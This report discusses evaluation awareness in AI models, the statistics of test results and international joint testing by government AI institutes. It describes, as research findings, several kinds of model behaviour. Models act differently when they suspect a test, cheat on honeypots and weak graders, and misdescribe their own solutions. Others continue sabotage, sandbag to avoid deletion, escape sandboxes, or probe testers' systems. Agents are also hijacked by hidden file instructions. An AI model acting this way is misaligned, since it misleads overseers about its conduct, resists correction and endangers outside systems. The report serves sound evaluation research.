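UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and published its findings on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind AISI's report, found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

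In an earlier alignment evaluation, AISI had models play research agents inside a frontier AI company and watched for sabotage. One version tested whether a model would carry on with a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about these results because the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour and models were getting better at recognising tests.

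### How often Claude models suspect a test

A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often suspicion affects behavior. Anthropic's system card, the document on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a new model, includes a narrower measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines this measure in detail. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal activity connected the suspicion to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

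Counting only the suspicions a model writes down can greatly understate how often it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). Hobbhahn's 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gave disclosure rates of 1–2% for Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model, and 20.6% for experimental models during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.

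| Model | What the testers counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Awareness of a test | 1–2% | Hobbhahn |
| Opus 4.6 | Correct identification of a test | 80% | IAPS |
| Opus 4.6 | Disclosure that it was aware of a test | 2.3% | IAPS |
| Opus 5.5 | Suspicion that shaped a choice | 36% | cheema |
| Mythos 5.2 | Suspicion that shaped a choice | 43% | cheema |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considering whether it was in a test | 96% | 凤凰网 |

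The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a "substantive choice" could be almost anything. The model might tell the user that the situation looks like a test, which Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow and which would hardly matter to a regulator. Or it might drop a plan to cheat, in which case the test would have failed to measure what the model does elsewhere.

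### Why suspicion affects propensity more than capability

A propensity test measures how a model tends to behave, and suspicion changes that behavior, much as drivers slow down when they see a police car. On a capability test, suspecting a test doesn't let the model do more than it is able to.

One small experiment shows how large the effect on behaviour might be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with an added line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

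This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it fits the results from a wider set of honeypots, where Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable 5.2 looked so honest that peralice first assumed the graders had made mistakes, but the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and had clearly improved only on traps it could distinguish from normal work.

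Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 10% of real jobs, it will cheat in about 8% of test runs and 31% of real jobs. These inputs come from different experiments, and Fable may have suspected a test in some of the runs behind the 34% figure, so this is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. But it shows that a test can understate cheating by a factor of about four even when every run is scored correctly.

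The same arithmetic applies to the sandbox results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or more awareness of tests explains why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in investigations of the July accident. We can compare the explanations by assuming that Mythos 5 never suspected a test and that suspicion always prevents an escape. If Mythos 5.2 were suspicious in 43% of scenarios, suspicion alone would cut the escape rate from 39% to about 22%, so training would have to explain most of the fall to 3.1%. If it were suspicious in 96%, suspicion alone would cut the rate to under 2%, and training might have done nothing. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which explanation is right without knowing how common suspicion was in the sandbox test itself.

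Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July accident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A tester therefore can't correct for suspicion by making every score a bit worse.

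Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, because a model that has learned to dismiss real people as part of a game may also do so outside the test. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

Suspicion distorts a capability test only if the model also has a reason to do badly and can do so convincingly. IAPS describes one such case, in which a model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. If a model did this skilfully across a whole hacking test, a government could conclude that hospitals had another year to prepare when they had no time left.

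### Why capability scores are usually too low

Even with an honest model, a capability score is normally a lower bound, because a user with better prompts, better tools or more computing power may get better results. On a long hacking task, extra tools and time could help much more than the answer format that improved GLM-5.2's performance in mathematics.

The score also applies to only one version of a model. UK AISI's Cooling Tower simulation has an industrial control system as its target. No model, including an early version of Mythos Preview, had solved it until a later version did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The newsletter post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes a substantial gap between the two versions across AISI's tests. Anyone who judged the finished product by the early version's result would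 have overestimated how safe the control systems were.

Three successes are not many, though. If the early version also had ten attempts and the two versions were equally capable, all three successes would fall in the later version's ten about 11% of the time. The successes still prove that the later version could do the task, so they set a lower bound on what the model can do. The 30% success rate is only an estimate with ordinary sampling error, and the true rate could be higher or well below that.

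Cheating can make a score too high. In the July 2026 study in which every model sometimes tried to cheat, AISI treated its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds because its monitor could miss some. The most extreme case came from a hacking test that AISI had misconfigured, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. If a model like that succeeds in stealing an answer, the tester may credit it with solving the intended problem, when it has shown a different hacking ability from the one being tested.

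Testers are also running out of suitable tasks. In November 2026 METR reported that AI capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Its main measure is the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts, counted in the time a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software tasks, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Another year at that pace would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Tasks that long are slow to write, and paying skilled people to do them for comparison is expensive. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models already usually matched or beat the people.

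Where there is no answer key, testers have to rely on judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on biology problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. It is hard to combine these results into a single measure of danger, because the model apparently saved the teams a lot of time but their plans probably wouldn't work.

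### What no successes in 41 tasks can rule out

A score of zero looks more definite than it is. Kimi K3, for instance, achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Let *p* be the chance of success on a task of this kind. If the tasks are independent, the chance of failing all 41 is (1 − *p*)⁴¹. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run of failures at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

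(1 − *p*)⁴¹ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 7%

A shortcut is to divide three by the number of tasks, which gives 7.3% here. If the true rate were 7%, an attacker with ten similar flaws to try would have about a 52% chance of succeeding on at least one.

Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 tasks without a success, and getting it below 0.1% takes almost 3,000. Few hacking tests are anywhere near that size, because each task needs a real vulnerability and a way to check the attack.

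The 7% bound also applies only to tasks drawn from the same population and attempted under the same conditions. All 41 tasks concern one part of one browser, so the bound doesn't cover a hospital's network. It also doesn't cover K3 with better tools or ten times the computing budget. Even within the browser, the tasks may be similar enough that 41 failures provide less information than 41 independent ones would.

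Evaluation awareness makes this much worse for tests of behaviour. With suspicion in 96% of runs, a tester who kept only the runs without it would have 40 left from a test of 1,000. If the model behaved perfectly in all 40, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour would again be about 7%. Those 40 runs might also be unusual, perhaps too short or simple to arouse suspicion. And the tester could identify them only by what the model wrote down, which would have missed most of Opus 4.6's awareness.

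### Whether the model is the right thing to test

A critic could accept all of this and still object that testers should examine the product people use, not the bare model. That product includes filters, tools and a memory, each of which can change after the test. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous version in early tests, though Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. Anthropic also sells a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly. Neither the looser blocking nor the extra speed requires a more capable model, but both change what a user can get done in a given time.

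Continual learning would make the problem harder. A model that keeps learning from its work, by updating its weights or storing notes, could gain a skill or a bad habit after testing ends. In AISI's July accident, later agents built on what an earlier one had left online, which a test of a single agent would not have shown.

Wide deployment creates a different difficulty, because even very rare behaviour can happen many times. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 jobs, a test with 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a million jobs would produce about 100 cases.

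This is a strong objection to treating a test score as a fixed property of a model, but a weaker one to testing models at all, since the danger of a product's tools depends partly on what the model can do with them. The most practical reply is for testers to state which version they examined, with which tools and safeguards, how many attempts the model had, how much those attempts cost and how often the model suspected a test. They can also list changes that would make the result obsolete, such as adding long-term memory or the ability to make payments. A bank could then check whether its own use still resembled the test.

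Writing an assumption down also lets someone check it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In every case, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all the tests, which shows how a single false assumption can affect a whole series of results.

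Tests repeated after release can cover new tools, the version that people actually use and whatever the model has learned since. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview shows why a government shouldn't test only the pre-release version. Retesting costs money and uses staff who could be testing the next model, so a regulator would probably want it after specified changes, with occasional surprise checks in between.

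White-box methods address evaluation awareness most directly. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, argues that without white-box access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Hobbhahn, who works there, reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. That is good evidence that some models had looked safer than they were. But the intervention may also disturb other parts of the model, so the model's behaviour afterwards may not match how it would act in ordinary use.

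Incidents provide evidence that no artificial test can match, but finding them takes work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the four cases. It later discovered that it had missed some transcripts, one of which contained the fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no more cases of similar or worse severity.

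Most of the 141,000 transcripts probably came from settings where the model could not have reached an outside system, so finding only three cases is less reassuring than it sounds. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a tester would need about 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and no government institute tests a new model on that scale before release.

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because these incidents had made it less certain. Incident data depends on access to records, and nobody can search the private computers of everyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 the way a developer can search its own servers.

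### Decisions that test results can support

A warning needs the least evidence because it requires only a lower bound on the model's ability. If a model has genuinely completed a network attack in a test, it is capable of at least that much, whatever doubts later arise about its motives, and defenders should know about it.

Test results can also justify a delay, particularly when testers have found something they can't yet explain. Delay costs the developer money and keeps a useful product from its customers, so the government should say what it is waiting for and when it will decide. Further scrutiny is a smaller burden than delay, and Mythos 5.2's high rate of suspicion is reason enough to ask for white-box tests, even though its sandbox results were much better than those of Mythos 5.

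It helps to decide before testing what score would count as crossing a risk threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody outside the company knew what score would have crossed it. If the developer decides after seeing the results, each model can look like a modest step up from the last one. But a regulator should avoid making a low rate of voiced suspicion about being tested a condition for release. The easiest way for a developer to meet that condition would be to train the model not to voice its suspicions, and testers would then lose one of their few warning signs.

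None of these results can support a certificate of safety. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and safe models always pass, then passing a test that catches 70% of dangerous models lowers that chance to about 3%. If dangerous models usually recognise the test and it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. A failure would be decisive in both cases, but a pass in the second case would provide almost no evidence of safety.

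A government that required proof of safety before release would never allow a model. Without that proof, a government can still permit a release for stated uses, require the developer to report incidents, and reopen the decision when the model or its tools change. To do so, it must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. A testing institute can inform that judgement but has no special authority to make it.

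## Joint testing by ten institutes

Nearly all the evaluations described so far came from a few well-funded teams in Britain, the United States and China. A government without such a team has to trust someone else's results or learn to produce its own. Since November 2024 a network of government institutes has been trying to help with both.

### What the network has agreed

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they signed a mission statement there and reviewed the results of a first joint test. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. China does not belong, and neither do Germany, Brazil or Israel,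 all of which have since set up their own institutes, according to an opinion piece from CEPA, a Washington think tank.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. CAISI (2026) said it would keep advocating for American interests in the network's discussions.

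UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, match their elicitation effort to that purpose, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should check for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also report each evaluation separately, write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow, and consider other languages and cultures. Members had not settled how much to publish when a method could help someone misuse a model.

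UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network finished its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. That document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), helps new evaluators run existing tests that software can score, most of which measure capability. It does not cover testing of agents, safeguards or propensity, or how to interpret results. A new institute could use it to give a model a science exam, but Kimi K3's attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2's refusals and Fable 5.2's honeypots are outside its scope. The members plan to work on agents next.

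### Three joint exercises

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same public tests to the same model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on school mathematics problems the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The teams compared code and transcripts, and traced the gap to differences in how long they let answers run and how they extracted the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, where the teams prompted the model in different ways, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

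In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which had one strand on languages and another on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the language strand. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and members newly translated more than 6,000 of them. A third model judged the responses, and then so did people who knew the language.

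Human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaks, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English. The models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the judging model rated many of these responses acceptable. Its ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu.

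Some prompts were not valid tests in every country. One was meant to test for copyright infringement using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A model that helped with the request would not have broken Canadian law.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a strand led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file contained a hijacker's instructions, or the request left out something the agent needed to know, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a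 message.

A larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller, open one passed about 23%. The scores reflect more than safety, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it. With 156 tasks and a single run, a score of 46% has a sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way.

Canada's team found that the agents seemed to resist hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but suspected that the agents just weren't capable enough in Farsi to carry the instructions out. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

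Two other models served as judges. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task the user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as innocent.

The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity strand. Its institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles, ten times each, and varied the settings. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models.

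### Who designed the tests and who ran them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines who controlled these exercises. It distinguishes authority over design (deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs). An institute can have one without the other. It can also write tasks without any say in how others score them.

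They made one record for each institute in each exercise, 29 in total because the United States did not take part in the third. Seven of these don't include the institute's role, because the report on the pilot lists only the pilot's three leaders. The table covers the other 22, so "1 of 2" means one of the two exercises in which an institute has a recorded role.

| Institute | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led |
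|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

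Institutes took a leading role in eight of the 22 records and ran models in all eight. They ran models in only five of the other 14. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise by the network when they checked in October 2026, so its joint tests all predate the models in the other cases.

### Kenya and Canada

In February 2025, Kenya's institute reviewed responses in Kiswahili and wrote the chapter on them. By July it was also designing tests, and it wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. Some of the tasks mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service that many Kenyans use. A tester in London could easily have overlooked mobile-money fraud. The testers working in Hindi replaced M-Pesa with an Indian equivalent.

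Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Four institutes that led neither strand contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise, and of these, only Kenya had no record of running a model.

Canada is much richer, yet there is no record of it running models either. It translated, reviewed and analysed responses in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped to analyse the hacking transcripts. So national income can't fully explain who runs the tests. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether either country chose its role. Canada's role was useful in any case, because the warning about Farsi came from people reading transcripts.

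It is less clear whether Kenya could repeat a test when a new model comes out. Its institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power. To repeat the February language test, it would need computers and engineers but no one's consent, because both models have open weights and the network put the datasets online with Singapore's free testing software. To repeat the July test on the closed model, it would also need the developer to keep selling or giving it access.

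Adan and colleagues note that automated scoring in July was least reliable in languages whose speakers had little control over the scoring tools. They do not claim that the lack of control made scoring less reliable, and the February results give some reason to doubt that it did. Scoring in February was worst in Japanese, although Japan had helped lead the exercise, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages where disagreement passed 5%. The July transcripts mixed code with translated text, which may simply be harder for a model to judge in a language it handles less well.

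### Twelve African projects

The same paper examines twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa from late 2022 to 2025, including Kenya's parts in two of the joint exercises. In four of the twelve, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In one of these four, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Barcelona analysed them on a single consumer graphics card. A hospital in Ghana or Uganda might have been able to afford the card, but it lacked the specialists and had no part in designing the study.

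In five projects, Africans designed the work but did not control the infrastructure it needed. Masakhane, an African research community, built a test called Uhura in six African languages. It ran the test on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI, where several co-authors worked. Two of the five reviewed existing tests or studies and ran no models.

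African teams designed the other three and controlled at least part of the infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed about 20 hours of high-end processor time, which the Hewlett Foundation paid for. A team from South African universities used its own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Adan and colleagues rate both as highly independent. They rate Lelapa AI, a South African company, as only partly independent because it got its processors through free Microsoft credits.

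No project got beyond partial independence through design alone. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is less striking than it sounds, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The result also depends on their coding rules. They treat a foundation's grant as the evaluator's own resource but a company's credits as only partly so, since the company can withdraw them. That makes sense while the grant lasts, but a foundation can decline to renew it.

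The evidence comes entirely from public documents, so a role that nobody recorded appears unfilled, and the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members'. The twelve projects were selected from visible ones and are not a representative sample. The joint exercises appear in both sets of evidence, so the African projects and the network's records provide less independent confirmation of each other than they might seem to.

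### Obstacles for a new institute

Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. More computing power is arriving. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) quotes Italy's ambassador to Kenya on the distribution of 1.5 million GPU hours, along with credits from Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. The GPU hours are equivalent to about 170 processors running nonstop for a year. Sunbird's study used 20 hours, so a small institute could do a lot with a tiny share, provided it could count on the same amount next year.

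None of the access programmes that the African projects used renews automatically. IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of support. An institute that has to reapply to a company before it can test the company's next model can't promise results, and it has a reason to avoid offending that company. Governments could replace the programmes' credits with public money, but the International Science Council (2026) reports that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies.

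Skilled people may be harder to find than processors. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* lists a shortage of AI professionals among the limits on Kenya's national plans. Australia dealt with its own needs in July 2025 by borrowing experts from several organisations, which is harder for a country that has fewer of them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* names five that helped, including the national science agency's data unit and a university institute.

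The joint exercises avoided the problem of secrecy by using mostly public tests and models that were already available. Governments care most about tests they can't share as easily. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would still withhold datasets on hacking and weapons, and what testers learn about jailbreaks. Trust between a few governments also affects who gets access to new models. According to an article from CEPA, UK AISI was the only non-American body able to examine Claude Mythos for safety. One of the institute's early staff, quoted in the article, traces its strong partnership with Washington to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Six of the network's ten members, including Kenya, are outside that alliance.

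A new institute can make the most progress on tests that fit its own country. AfroBench covers 64 African languages, but many of its tasks are adapted from English, so a low score may reflect a poor translation. Writing ten good tasks about Kenyan fraud takes knowledge of Kenyan fraud and very little computing power. In another paper for the network, France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to identify the decision a test will inform and to begin with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

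### Ways to share the work

Few countries could afford a complete institute, although having one would let each country test whatever worried it most and check everyone else's results. If every country built one, scarce engineers would spend their time writing the same tests. CEPA's article also warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping regimes. A developer with fifty requests for early access would probably grant a few and ignore the rest.

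Neighbouring countries could share one institute. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool what needs scale, including testing, while each keeps control of how it uses AI. East African countries might also share an institute, since Kiswahili is spoken in several of them. They would have to agree on who hosts it and who pays, which is hard even in Europe, where Brookings describes governments competing to host computing centres. The EU's AI Office is already a shared evaluator of a kind, but France kept its own institute and seat in the network.

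Washington might object to some pooling too. Brookings describes a draft letter in which the State Department tells partners that they cannot combine Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The letter's immediate target is WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation, and nobody outside the department knows whether it will be sent. But its wording is broad enough to make a government hesitate before joining an independent testing body.

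The network has mostly divided the labour. Singapore built one platform so that the ten institutes didn't each have to build their own, and native speakers did the work that only they could do. The drawback is that each exercise gives the leader more practice at running tests, while the translators only get more practice at translating.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models. Kenya could lead the tasks on mobile-money fraud and run the models for all participants. Its first attempt would probably be slower and rougher than Singapore's, but afterwards the network would have another institute that could do this work.

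Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another's test result instead of repeating the test. Computer security has worked this way for more than 25 years. *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026), by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, argues that evaluation is far more valuable when different countries' systems work together.

### How the Common Criteria work

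In the 1990s, a company that sold a secure operating system to several governments could face separate evaluations under American, Canadian and European rules. The governments combined their rules into one standard, the Common Criteria, and in 1998 Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to accept each other's certificates. More than 30 countries now take part. The manufacturer typically pays an approved laboratory to test a product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

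This was possible partly because the founders were close allies that already had testing schemes, so each had something to offer the others. They also agreed on a detailed testing method as well as a list of requirements, and their national bodies review one another's work. Manufacturers wanted the arrangement because one evaluation opened many markets. Countries without a testing scheme can join and accept certificates without issuing any.

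Even so, recognition once covered only the lowest four of seven levels of scrutiny. In 2014 the members cut this to the lowest two, except for products that follow a specification the members developed jointly for that product type. Some European countries went on recognising higher levels among themselves, where they trusted each other's laboratories more.

The network's guidance for AI testing is much looser than the Common Criteria, its members do not inspect each other, and nobody has agreed on a pass mark. A security evaluation can also take months, and a developer may release two newer AI models in that time. Institutes could most easily start accepting each other's results with the routine automated tests in the guidance, because they can agree on the settings in advance and compare scores. Accepting other countries' certificates would give Kenya results it cannot produce itself, but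 those countries would still decide what to test for.

### How much repetition is worth paying for

Recognition saves institutes from repeating each other's tests, but the network found its first mistake by repeating one. If Singapore had run the mathematics test alone in 2024 and everyone else had accepted its result of 89.9%, nobody would have had much reason to look for an error. Shared tools can also let errors go unnoticed. Several institutes use Britain's Inspect, so a fault in it could distort all their results in the same way, and the results would seem to confirm each other. The judging models in the July exercise were too lenient in most languages, and an institute that relied on them would have thought the agents safer than they were.

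Conflicting standards also let a developer advertise whichever result is most favorable, and a bank comparing two models cannot tell whether the scores differ because of the models or the testers. The pilot suggests that testers can limit this harm by describing their methods. Scores on the reading test differed by more than nine points, but the teams could see why because they had written down their prompts.

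A second institute can check a result by reading a sample of transcripts instead of repeating the whole test. Singapore's scoring fault changed its result by about 6 percentage points. If the fault affected 6.3% of the answers, a reviewer at another institute who read 50 transcripts at random would have had about a 96% chance of seeing at least one affected answer. This kind of check takes little effort, but for Kiswahili transcripts it requires someone who reads Kiswahili and understands how the test works.

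Whether a test needs repeating also depends on its result. Other institutes can confirm a successful attack from the transcript. If the attack fails, a second team with different tools should make its own attempt before a government relies on the result to protect a power grid.
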